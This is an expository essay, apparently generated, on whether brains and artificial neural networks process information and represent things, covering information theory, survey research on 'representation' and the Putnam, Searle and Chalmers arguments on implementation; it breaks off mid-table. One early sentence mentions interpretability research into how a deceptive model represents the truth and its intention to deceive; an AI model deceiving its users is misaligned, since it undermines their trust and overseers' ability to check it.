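# Representation and information processing in brains and artificial neural networks

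## How brains and artificial networks came to be described as information processors

Neuroscientists commonly describe the brain as an organ that takes in information through the senses, transforms it through a series of internal states and uses the result to act. Engineers describe artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, in almost the same way. Most people who use this information-processing framing also think that some of the internal states are representations, meaning that they stand for something. A pattern of firing in the visual cortex might stand for a face, for example, and a pattern of numbers inside a language model might stand for the city of Paris. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, a representation requires beyond a reliable correlation with the thing it stands for.

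Critics object that such descriptions hold only relative to an observer, who decides which physical states to match with which symbols and meanings. The objection matters in practice for AI because researchers look inside networks to find out what the networks are doing. One question that *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) raises about a deceptive model is how it represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive. If representations exist only relative to an observer, any answer will be partly, perhaps wholly, a fact about the person interpreting the network.

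### Logic and communication theory

The vocabulary has two main roots, and the older one is logic. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, just as a proposition is true or false. To simplify, they assumed that a neuron fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at about the same time, that any active inhibitory connection blocks it, that each connection adds one step of delay, and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, whether a neuron fires is equivalent to a logical statement about which neurons fired one step earlier. A neuron that needs two simultaneous inputs computes "and", a neuron that needs only one of the two computes "or", and an inhibitory connection supplies "not".

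McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion as their worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while a longer touch feels only cold. They wrote two rules to produce this result. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They then built a small net that obeys these rules. They also proved that every net without loops can be described by rules of this kind, and that a net exists for every such set of rules, so long as no neuron has to fire when nothing else has. Nets with loops were harder to analyze, but they remarked that a net with a tape to read and write on can compute exactly what can be computed by a Turing machine, the abstract device Alan Turing had used to define computation a few years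 earlier.

McCulloch and Pitts moved from logic to meaning in a few sentences. McCulloch had long thought of a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition asserting that its adequate stimulus had occurred. The two concluded that mental events are about things because neural activity is "inherently propositional" in this way. Their theorems establish that logic can describe the net, but the conclusion about mental events needs a further premise, that a neuron's firing means whatever suffices to set it off. They were more careful about inferring a net from behaviour. They pointed out that indefinitely many different nets satisfy any one of their logical expressions, so nobody can tell from behaviour alone which one is in the skull.

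The other source of this description is communications engineering. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948, and as Dimitrov, Lazar and Victor recount, others applied it to nerve cells almost at once. In their 1952 paper *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, MacKay and McCulloch asked how much information one synaptic connection could transmit per second. The answer depended on the code. If only the presence or absence of a pulse counts, the limit is the maximum rate of firing. If the interval between pulses counts too, the same connection could in typical cases transmit several times more. So within ten years of co-inventing the logical calculus, McCulloch was considering a neural code in which most of the information was in the timing of pulses.

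Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, credits McCulloch, Pitts, Shannon, Turing, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener with combining these strands into a single discipline. Shannon was uneasy about how far the fashion had spread, and warned in 1956 that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy, do not solve all our problems".

### Activations, layers and directions

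Modern artificial networks descend from the nets of 1943 but use graded numbers instead of all-or-none pulses. A unit in such a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the unit's activation for that input. Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve the network's outputs, so nobody knows in advance what a given unit will respond to.

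For each input, a layer of 4,000 units produces a vector, a list of 4,000 numbers that can be thought of as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the units' values, in which some weights can be negative. For example, suppose that units A and B take the values (3, 2) and (2, 1) on two photographs of faces, and (2, 3) and (1, 2) on two photographs of houses. Neither unit alone separates faces from houses, since each takes the value 2 once for a face and once for a house. But the direction A minus B does, because its value is +1 for both faces and −1 for both houses. Neuroscientists analyze the firing rates of many neurons recorded together in the same way.

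Deep learning's layered architecture came with a vocabulary of representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a canonical 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues that defined deep-learning methods as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". In a network trained to classify images, for example, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones may become sensitive to parts of objects. Engineers say that each layer "encodes" or "represents" the image at a more abstract level. According to Landau and Keren, they usually mean that the layer holds an internal encoding of data that the model can use for some operation. This is a good working notion, but philosophers of mind typically require more of a representation. Landau and Keren object that people move from the engineering notion to the philosophical one without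 noticing that this step needs an argument.

### What 0.53 bits amounts to

The word "information" has an exact definition, which *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates with a coin flip. Someone flips a fair coin out of your sight and truthfully tells you whether it came up heads. You had two equally likely possibilities and now have one, so your uncertainty has fallen by 1 bit. In general, one variable carries information about another if knowing the first makes you, on average, less uncertain about the second.

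Now take some internal state that is active on 90% of the trials that show a face and on 10% of the trials that do not, where half the trials show faces. Out of 100 trials, the state is active on 45 with a face and 5 without, and silent on 5 with a face and 45 without. Before you look at the state, you are in the position of the person waiting for the coin, with 1 bit of uncertainty. If you then find the state active, the probability of a face rises to 90%, and if you find it silent, the probability falls to 10%. Either way you are left with a nine-to-one bet, whose uncertainty under Shannon's formula is

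0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

The state has removed the rest, so it carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about faces.

The same mathematics serves both fields because this calculation depends only on the counts. "Active" might mean that a neuron fired at least five times in a tenth of a second, that an artificial unit's activation exceeded 1, or that a layer's activation along some direction was positive. If the counts are the same, the answer is 0.53 bits in each case.

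It is also why we can conclude so little about meaning from the figure. If every face in the experiment had a round outline and nothing else did, the state would also carry 0.53 bits about roundness, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer one reading to the other. The measure is also symmetrical, so the presence of a face carries 0.53 bits about the neuron, though nobody thinks that faces represent neurons. A neuron that was active on 10% of face trials and 90% of the others would get the same score. Timme and Lapish write that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, one learns that their activities are related to some extent and little else, not even whether one excites or inhibits the other.

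The figure itself depends partly on how often the experimenter shows faces. If faces appear on 10% of the trials instead of half, and the state's behaviour stays exactly the same, the figure drops to about 0.21 bits.

### Vehicle, content and implementation

The calculation of 0.53 bits leaves out the possibility of misrepresentation, which many philosophers take to be the mark of real representation. A paper map of a city illustrates this possibility. The pattern of ink is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, and the layout of the streets is the content, what the vehicle represents. If a flood carries off a bridge, the ink stays the same but the map is now wrong. On 5 trials in 100 the state was active with no face in view. Those trials lower the figure, but we can call them mistakes only if we have already decided that the state is supposed to mean "face".

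The same map can be used for a computation. A walker who lays a string along the printed streets, then pulls it straight and holds it against the scale bar, has added up the lengths of the separate stretches. The string implements this addition. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it carries out, and different systems can implement the same computation. He and colleagues illustrate this with a cash register, an example borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr. The register adds, but it may do so in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and the parts that carry out the steps may be mechanical or made of silicon.

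### Epstein's attack and the reply

In *The empty brain* (May 2016), the psychologist Robert Epstein rejected the description of brains as information processors, claiming that people are not born with information, representations, algorithms or memories and never develop them. He argued that each age has likened the mind to its best technology (hydraulics, then clockwork, then the telegraph) and that the computer is only the latest example. He also argued that the description rests on a bad syllogism: computers behave intelligently, computers process information, so everything that behaves intelligently processes information.

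Epstein also offered a demonstration in which a student who had seen dollar bills thousands of times drew one badly from memory, then much better with a bill in front of her. He asked why she could not simply retrieve a representation of the bill if her brain had stored one. He also described how a baseball player can catch a fly ball without predicting its path, by moving so that the ball keeps a constant visual relation to its surroundings.

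The syllogism is invalid, but it is hard to find anyone who relied on it. McCulloch and Pitts argued from thresholds and all-or-none firing, when there were hardly any computers to draw an analogy from. The student's drawing is evidence against a stored photograph, but not against a sketchy, partial record, which would produce just such a drawing. Epstein himself grants that seeing dollar bills changed her brain in a way that let her visualise one, and a defender of representations would say that this change is what they mean by a representation. The baseball case is a better argument, because it shows that a skilled act may need far less internal modelling than one would have guessed. Still, a player who corrects course must have some state that varies with the ball's drift, and that state carries information in Shannon's sense, whether or not it should be called a representation.

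The best-known reply to Epstein relies on that technical sense. In Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016), David Krakauer, a complexity theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, said that Epstein had confused mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. Krakauer defined information as the reduction of uncertainty, and said that brains constantly reduce uncertainty about the world by an amount that can be measured. He added that the theory has proved useful in cochlear implants and in robotic limbs that people control with their brains.

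Krakauer seems right about this, since a neuron with the firing pattern in the calculation above carries 0.53 bits whatever metaphor we use. But this establishes little, because tree rings also carry information about past rainfall, and few people would call a tree an information processor for that reason. *Information processing, computation, and cognition* (Piccinini and Scarantino, 2010) observes that cognitive scientists use both "computation" and "information processing" to mean different things, sometimes without realising it. A blog post, *Computation vs. Information Processing*, defines computing as handling digits according to rules, and carrying information as raising the probability that some source is in a certain state. A pocket calculator adding random digits computes without carrying information. Piccinini and Scarantino defend the relevance of both notions to cognitive science,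 in carefully separated senses. Their defence is stronger than Krakauer's because it does not use one sense of a word to support a claim that depends on another.

Other critics have put the objection more carefully than Epstein did. Hipólito (2022), in *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, grants that computational models of the brain are useful and denies that the brain must therefore contain what the models contain. A model of the weather is full of equations, after all, and no one supposes that the clouds are solving them. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, finds it ironic that a science which set out to expel God from the study of the mind should insist on treating the brain as an artifact, a thing somebody made for a purpose. (Epstein's own later proposal, according to AIBRT's *Mind and Brain*, a page of the institute where he works, is that the brain is a transducer.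 That is an engineering term too.)

Artificial networks raise the same problem, even though they run on computers. Epstein accepts that computers "really do operate on symbolic representations of the world", and gives the example of the pattern of bits that stands for the letter *d*. That pattern stands for *d* because engineers agreed that it should and wrote the agreement down, but no one wrote down what A minus B stands for in a trained network. Epstein's concession therefore covers file formats but not learned activations, which are in the same position as the brain.

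### Three choices an observer might make

"It's all relative to the observer" can mean several things, and it helps to ask what exactly the observer is supposed to be choosing.

Which computation a neuron performs may depend on how its activity is interpreted. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "and" if firing counts as "true". If silence counts as "true", the same neuron computes "or" with no physical change, because it is silent whenever at least one input is. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle went much further and argued that, on a simple enough notion of implementation, even a rock or a wall implements any computation.

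The observer might instead be choosing the vehicles, the states that represent. These could be single units, directions, whole layers, or, as MacKay and McCulloch saw, the gaps between pulses. The distinction between a network's states and its fixed machinery may also be a choice. *The brain in theory*, a book excerpt in The Transmitter, points out that the modeller decides which quantities are variables and which are parameters held fixed while the model runs. In a brain, the strengths of the synapses also keep changing.

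The choice may instead concern the content. Two researchers can agree on the computation and the vehicle but disagree over whether the state means "face" or "round outline". Evidence that settles one of these choices may leave the others open, so an experiment that identifies the vehicle does not by itself refute someone who thinks that content depends on the observer's interpretation.

The word "choice" is also ambiguous. It can mean stipulating what something represents, or picking out a real pattern because it is of interest. A map can involve both. A red line marks a bus route only because the mapmaker said so in the legend, and if the legend had said "cycle path", the line would have marked a cycle path. Someone also chose to draw a contour line at 500 metres rather than 487, for readers interested in hills. But the shape of the hillside determines where that line runs, and a surveyor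 who draws it elsewhere has made an error.

Only some claims about what internal states represent can be tested. An experimenter who chooses to ask about faces, sets a cut-off for "active" and shows faces on half the trials could still find that the activity carries no information about faces. Another experimenter might wait until the recording is over and then declare that each pattern meant whatever was on the screen at the time. By that method, the hum of the laboratory's refrigerator would also encode faces perfectly, provided that no two moments of the hum were exactly alike. Such a claim can never fail because it makes no prediction about the next picture.

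## Surveys and reviews of what researchers mean by "representation"

Testing the claim that some state represents faces requires knowing what would count as representing them. People often use a word competently without being able to define it, so instead of asking scientists for a definition, Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, told researchers about brain recordings and asked which words they would use to describe the recordings. They sent 14,338 emails (university servers blocked many) and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people, most of them psychologists, neuroscientists or philosophers. The published statistics imply that about 520 remained after exclusions, for instance of people who could not say what the survey had been about.

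The scenarios described studies in which volunteers looked at pictures, such as alternating faces and houses, while researchers recorded their brain activity. One recording site was the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces. Survey participants rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three descriptions implied that the activity stands for something: it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two were merely causal, that the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it. The sixth was that the activity carries information about the stimulus.

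Every participant went through four such studies, in random order.

- **Scale.** Some participants read that a microelectrode had recorded a single neuron, others that a scanner had measured a whole area. This accounted for at most 0.1% of the variation in ratings, while the choice of description accounted for about 20%. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions. On "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around that average instead of splitting into two camps.
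- **Selectivity.** The area responded either to faces alone or to houses as well. Selectivity raised agreement over the six descriptions taken together, accounting for about 3% of the variation. For "represents" on its own, the effect was significant among psychologists (p < 0.001) but not among neuroscientists (p = 0.059, against a threshold of 0.005 fixed in advance).
- **Function.** Some participants read only that the area's activity correlated with faces. Others also learned, with the help of diagrams, that the area belonged to a wider network. Favela and Machery found no sign that this affected anyone's willingness to say "represents".
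- **Error.** An area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a mistake, but the average answers of neuroscientists and psychologists fell on the "disagree" side of the scale. Philosophers were less reluctant.

Yet when asked later in the survey whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines answered yes. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably imprecise. Researchers seem unsure what brain activity must be like to count as a representation, and what follows if it does. Favela and Machery think scientists should either sharpen the concept or drop it, but do not say which.

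### Richmond's reply

Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the study, accepted its findings but not its conclusion. He argued that a concept can be useful to science without dividing things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. Researchers who model traffic with fluid mechanics do not believe that traffic is a fluid. The concept gives them modelling tools, and a questionnaire asking whether traffic is a fluid would miss this. He recommended following psychologists who study the concept of function by testing what people can predict after describing something in functional terms. He added in a footnote that scientists may hedge when philosophers ask the questions, since philosophers have a reputation for being particular about the word "representation".

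Richmond seems right that the survey does not show the concept to be useless. But his traffic example is a problem for anyone who wants representations to be real, because traffic isn't a fluid. If neurons represent only in the sense that traffic flows, a critic can accept every useful model and still say that representation is part of the description and not of the brain. This view is close to Frances Egan's deflationary account, on which content is a gloss that theorists add to a computational explanation. Still, whether a fluid model correctly predicts where jams will form depends on the traffic, not on the modeller's choice.

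The survey suggests that researchers have no shared rule about what counts as the vehicle of a representation, since a neuron and a whole area seemed equally good candidates. So two people who disagree over whether an area represents faces may just be using the word differently. But no poll can establish whether the states themselves depend on observers. Astronomers disagreed about the word "planet", but Pluto's orbit did not depend on them. Unanimity would not settle the matter either. Everyone agrees that a ten-pound note is worth ten pounds, but it has that value only because people treat it as if it does.

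### Information, usability and use

Favela and Machery dropped computer scientists from their recruitment, so their survey has no data on how people in machine learning use the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers both neuroscience and machine learning. The group, which includes Richmond, is made up of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, and they doubt that even they could agree on one definition. They instead sort the existing notions into three levels, and stress that higher levels are not better, because the levels serve different research projects.

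At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the statistical sense. Researchers can then ask what a state varies with and how much information about the input it retains. For example, a neuroscientist can show that a cell in the primary visual cortex responds to edges. A machine-learning researcher can ask whether a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) keeps all the information in an image that matters for a task and discards the rest.

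Level 1 has the same two gaps as the calculation of 0.53 bits. First, it does not determine which of several correlated contents a cell represents, so the visual cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture. Second, it does not allow a representation to be wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the view may reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

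Machine learning researchers habitually call any hidden layer a "representation", which fits Level 1. The definition in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) also requires relevance to later tasks, but at Level 1 any function of the data counts unless it gives the same output for every input. Even an untrained network with random weights will almost always have Level 1 representations.

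Landau and Keren objected to sliding from the engineering sense of "representation" to the philosophical one. Kieval (2026) makes a related point in a chapter called *Representation Learning Without Representationalism*. According to Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, he warns against inferring philosophical representationalism directly from the success of representation learning. (Representationalism is roughly the view that a system's abilities depend on inner states that stand for things.) In a network whose layers form a single chain, all the information the output receives about the input passes through every hidden layer, so success shows that each layer as a whole contributes. But a layer correlates with many things, and success alone does not show which of them the later layers respond to.

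A separate debate concerns whether a whole network can represent the phenomenon that scientists use it to study. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that these networks do represent their targets, in a highly idealized way. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic networks, built with few theoretical constraints, do not meet the conditions for doing so. Neither answer would settle what a network's activations represent. A forecasting network might represent a storm for the meteorologists who use it even if none of its activations represented anything on their own.

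Level 2 adds that the information must be potentially useful, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, that a later stage could read it, or both. Information can be present in a form that a later stage cannot read. Suppose that two units take the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two photographs of faces, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two photographs of houses. The two values together distinguish the faces from the houses, but no weighted sum of them puts both faces on one side of a cut-off and both houses on the other. If later units compute the size of the difference between the two values, the result is 1 for both faces and 0 for both houses. This step makes the information easier to read, although processing can never add information about the input.

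Researchers at Level 2 can ask how a system could perform a task. They usually use a linear decoder, which estimates a property from a weighted sum of the system's activity. Baker and colleagues describe a typical neural hypothesis, that a linear decoder can distinguish faces from other things using activity in the fusiform face area but cannot identify the person. In their machine-learning example, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of an image classifier trained only to name objects, but not from its input or output.

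Level 2 gives a more definite content than Level 1, but the researcher supplies part of that content. Wall texture is irrelevant if a rat's task is to run a maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because a rough wall is a way out. Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 does not determine which description of the task is right. Readability also depends on the reader. An encrypted file, for example, arguably represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. A state can also be relevant and readable without affecting anything the system does.

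Level 3 requires that the system use the state. A researcher can then study how the system actually performs the task, usually by interfering with it. For example, intervening on the middle temporal area, a motion-sensitive region of a monkey's visual cortex, influences the monkey's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. In a language model, the corresponding test is to alter a state that correlates with some concept and check whether the output changes as predicted.

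Such experiments can leave open what the activity represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey, but they still dispute whether the activity there means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but does not yet understand.

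At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests that researchers who write "represents" often have more in mind than they have demonstrated.

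Baker and colleagues say that the user of a representation is whatever process takes up the state and performs the task, often a later brain area or layer. The user can also be outside the brain. For example, a security system could use someone's brain waves as a login, regardless of their role in the brain, and the same activity would then have a different content for the security system. Content is in this sense relative to the user, but a later brain area uses a signal whether or not any scientist is watching. Baker and colleagues think that the question of whether brains "really" have representations matters much less once there are several notions of representation to choose from. One can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it.

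### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) believe that neuroscientists already agree implicitly on what is characteristic of representation. They divide the evidence into four dimensions.

A response is sensitive to a feature, such as whether a picture shows a face, if one can infer the feature from the response. It is specific to the feature if the feature explains most of the variation in the response. It is invariant to something else, such as lighting, if lighting makes no further difference once the feature is fixed. Writing *s* for the feature of interest, *r* for the response and *n* for the other feature, the measures are:

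sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

H is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits, I is the information two variables carry about each other, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a group of neurons has four equally common firing patterns, one each for bright faces, dim faces, bright houses and dim houses. The pattern always distinguishes faces from houses, so it carries the full 1 bit of information about whether there is a face, and sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. But four equally common patterns have 2 bits of variability, so specificity is 1/2. Among the faces, and likewise among the houses, lighting explains all the remaining variation, so invariance to lighting is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

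Functionality means that later processes use the response as a source of information about the feature. Statistics alone cannot establish this. For example, if activity leaks from one brain area into a neighbour that has no role in the task, the neighbour may be highly sensitive to the feature without being functional.

These measures can correct mistakes about content. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. Neurons that respond only to colour will look sensitive to ripeness. Testing a variety that can be ripe while green reveals the error, because among apples of one colour the response carries no information about ripeness. Similarly, round clocks and faces in square frames could help to show whether the content is "face" or "round outline". The experimenter still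 chooses which alternatives to test, and no such experiment can separate features that always occur together.

Pohl and colleagues describe three well-known lines of research as evidence of implicit agreement. One of these is on number. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items shown, but some studies found that the response in this region also depends on the items' size. Researchers therefore dispute whether the region represents number or a mixture of number and size, but according to Pohl and colleagues, none of them doubts that invariance is relevant.

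This optimism may be compatible with Favela and Machery's results, although the two appear to conflict. Pohl and colleagues hold that strong evidence for a representation emerges only from a combination of studies. Someone applying that standard to a brief description of a single experiment might well answer "neither agree nor disagree", because a diagram of a network does not prove that the network uses the signal, and one response to a house could be noise. The selectivity result is harder to explain this way, because neuroscientists' use of "represents" should have shifted more clearly when the area became perfectly selective. Pohl and colleagues also chose their own examples, all from mature and much-discussed research, so these are weaker evidence of how neuroscientists in general use the word than a survey would be.

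## Arguments that computation exists only relative to an observer

Pohl and colleagues propose measures of what a given list of firing patterns carries information about. To draw up the list, someone must first decide which physical states count as the same pattern. Several philosophers have argued that this step undermines everything after it. If people may group physical states however they like, they can find any computation in any object, so finding that a brain or a network computes something is not a discovery about it.

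### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the most detailed version of this argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He considered finite-state automata, which are among the simplest computing devices. The most basic kind has a fixed list of states and a rule for each state that determines the next one. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A. If it starts in A, it goes A, B, A, B for as long as it runs.

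According to Putnam, a rock's total physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can divide four minutes of the rock's history into s1, everything it goes through in the first minute, s2 for the second minute, and so on up to s4. We can then define a new physical state, "s1 or s3", and map it to A, and define another, "s2 or s4", and map it to B. Over the four minutes the rock is in A, then B, then A, then B, as the rules require.

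The same trick works for more complicated automata. Suppose an automaton has three states, where A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to itself. Suppose we map s1 to A, s2 to B, and "s3 or s4" to C. Under this mapping, the same rock runs A, B, C, C in the same four minutes. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of this kind. So if implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

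As with the refrigerator's hum that "encoded" faces, the labels come after the states, so they cannot fail to fit.

### What the rock would have done

One might object that "s1 or s3" is just two unrelated states joined by "or", not a real state of the rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, chose not to rely on this objection because he saw no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural ones. The objection might also rule out too much, since an engineer who treats "any activation above 1" as a single state is also grouping many different physical conditions.

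Chalmers objected instead that Putnam had left out most of what a rule requires. The rule "A leads to B" covers every occasion on which the system is in A, including occasions that never arise. If a cloud had covered the sun after the first minute, the rock would have cooled and might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam's attempted proof that being in A causes the rock to move into B assumes that we know how its surroundings will affect it during the second minute. With that knowledge, anyone could predict the rock's state during the second minute, however its states were grouped.

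Each press of a bedside lamp's push switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, in any weather. If nobody presses the switch, the lamp stays as it is. The rock, by contrast, matches only the record of one particular run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace.

However, Chalmers then showed that a small addition to the rock overcomes this objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably steps through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. Each dial setting gives a separate, reliable sequence of states, which is enough to satisfy every rule of any automaton without inputs, including rules that never come into play on a given run. Chalmers thinks this shows only that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed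 sequence of states that ends in a loop. With inputs, one state can lead to many others, depending on the input.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This claim may matter in debates about consciousness, where one can doubt that possibilities that never occurred affect what someone is experiencing now. It matters much less to people who study networks, because they want to know what a network will do with the next input, and a trace covers only past inputs.

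### A machine that always outputs zero

Putnam claimed that a system implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares, whatever is going on inside. He did not claim that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs. If he is right, there is no further fact about how a system arrives at its answers. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that two standard procedures, bubble sort and merge sort, put the same list into the same order by different steps. On the view they attribute to Putnam and Searle, which procedure a physical system follows is "in the eye of the beholder".

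Chalmers tests Putnam's claim on two machines. One outputs zero for every number it receives. The other determines whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. They behave identically, but surely the first machine isn't testing for primes.

Suppose that the first machine keeps a record of its inputs. Map the state "has received 7" to "has found that 7 is prime", and the state "has received 8" to "has found that 8 is not prime". This mapping also gives the right answer for inputs that did not occur. If the machine had received 8 instead of 7, it would have been in the state that maps to "not prime". Yet the machine has done no arithmetic, because the person who wrote the mapping did it all. Chalmers proves more generally that any system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. He calls this "quite counterintuitive"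 but accepts it for automata of this kind.

This version of the argument is a much more serious problem for claims about what trained networks compute than the rock example is. A hidden layer with thousands of units will usually have a different activation for every input, so it can serve as a record of inputs in much the same way. With a large enough dictionary, someone could translate those activations into the steps of almost any procedure that gives the same outputs. There is a theorem that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. Knowing every weight or testing more inputs doesn't rule out these translations.

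### Parts that can vary separately

Chalmers's solution was to require a match between the parts of the system and the parts of the computation. A program that tests for primes might keep the number in one place, the current divisor in another and the remainder in a third. He therefore defined a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values:

[S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ]

Each entry in the automaton's list has a rule that specifies how its next value depends on the previous list and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each entry corresponds to a distinct region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. For example, a system that computes remainders must produce 1 when the number is 7 and the divisor is 3, and it must produce 3 if someone changes only the divisor, to 4.

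The machine that always outputs zero fails this test because it has no separate part for the divisor. One could still get around the test by building a system in which every part stores the complete histories of all the parts. But with three parts, each part's record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and Chalmers notes that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe.

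On this definition, very few physical systems implement a given complex computation. Chalmers grants that computation is relative to the observer in a weak sense, because one system can implement many automata at once and people choose which to describe. But each description is still objectively true or false of the system.

He left two problems open. First, his definition counts the ever-growing system as an implementation, but the system shouldn't count even if someone could build it. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, or requiring every part to be causally relevant, but does not work out either idea in detail. Second, requiring distinct regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can move a value from one part of the hardware to another and go on computing with it.

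The second problem is serious for neural networks. In the earlier example with two units, the direction A minus B separated faces from houses. Suppose the direction A plus B represents something else, such as brightness. Both directions use the same units, so they do not occupy distinct regions and could not be two parts of a computation under the strict definition. Yet each can vary without the other. Changing the units' values from (3, 2) to (2, 3) reverses the difference but leaves the sum at 5, while changing them from (3, 2) to (4, 3) raises the sum to 7 but leaves the difference at 1.

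This seems to be the kind of independence Chalmers wanted, and he allows that a weaker condition than distinct regions might be enough. But he warns against dropping the condition altogether. If any grouping of whole states can count as a part, his definition becomes no stricter than the one that counted the zero machine as testing for primes. Weighted sums are much more restricted than arbitrary groupings, but even two units allow infinitely many directions. So Chalmers gives a good reason to reject the rock example, but he doesn't give a rule for picking out the vehicles in a network.

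### Searle's wall

John Searle gave a famous similar example in a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. Chalmers's reply also applies to this example. Even if the molecules did pass through a matching sequence, they would almost certainly not have followed the program's rules under other conditions.

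Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, which might include causal relations among program states, could probably block the conclusion that everything computes everything. His main claim, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", did not depend on that conclusion. By syntax he meant formal symbols such as 0 and 1. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but people define carburettors by a physical effect that they produce, and a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone assigns symbols to it. Searle argued that on the standard definition of a computer, all that matters is that someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

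Searle repeated the claim in a 1992 book. In The New York Review of Books, he distinguished it from his better-known Chinese Room argument, in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding the language. He took the Chinese Room to show that being a symbol is not enough to have meaning. His later claim is that physical states are not even symbols unless someone treats them as symbols.

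In a network whose causal structure is completely known, a researcher can set any unit's activation to any value and measure the effect on any other unit. If raising unit 12 by 1 always lowers unit 40 by 0.3, that is a fact about how one part affects another, like the facts that make something a carburettor, and Searle has no reason to deny it. Chalmers's definition of implementation also sorts systems by how their parts affect one another.

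A follower of Searle could reply that the chip contains only voltages, and that engineers decided which pattern of voltages stands for 0.3. That's true, and they built the chip's arithmetic to fit their decision. But, as with the bits for the letter *d*, their decision does not determine what a learned state such as unit 12 stands for. Searle's argument therefore applies to the names researchers give a network's learned states, but not to the effects of those states.

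### One gate, two functions

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes an electronic counterpart, taken from Spencer and colleagues, to the neuron that computes either "and" or "or". This gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading if 5 V means 1 | Reading if 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
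| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
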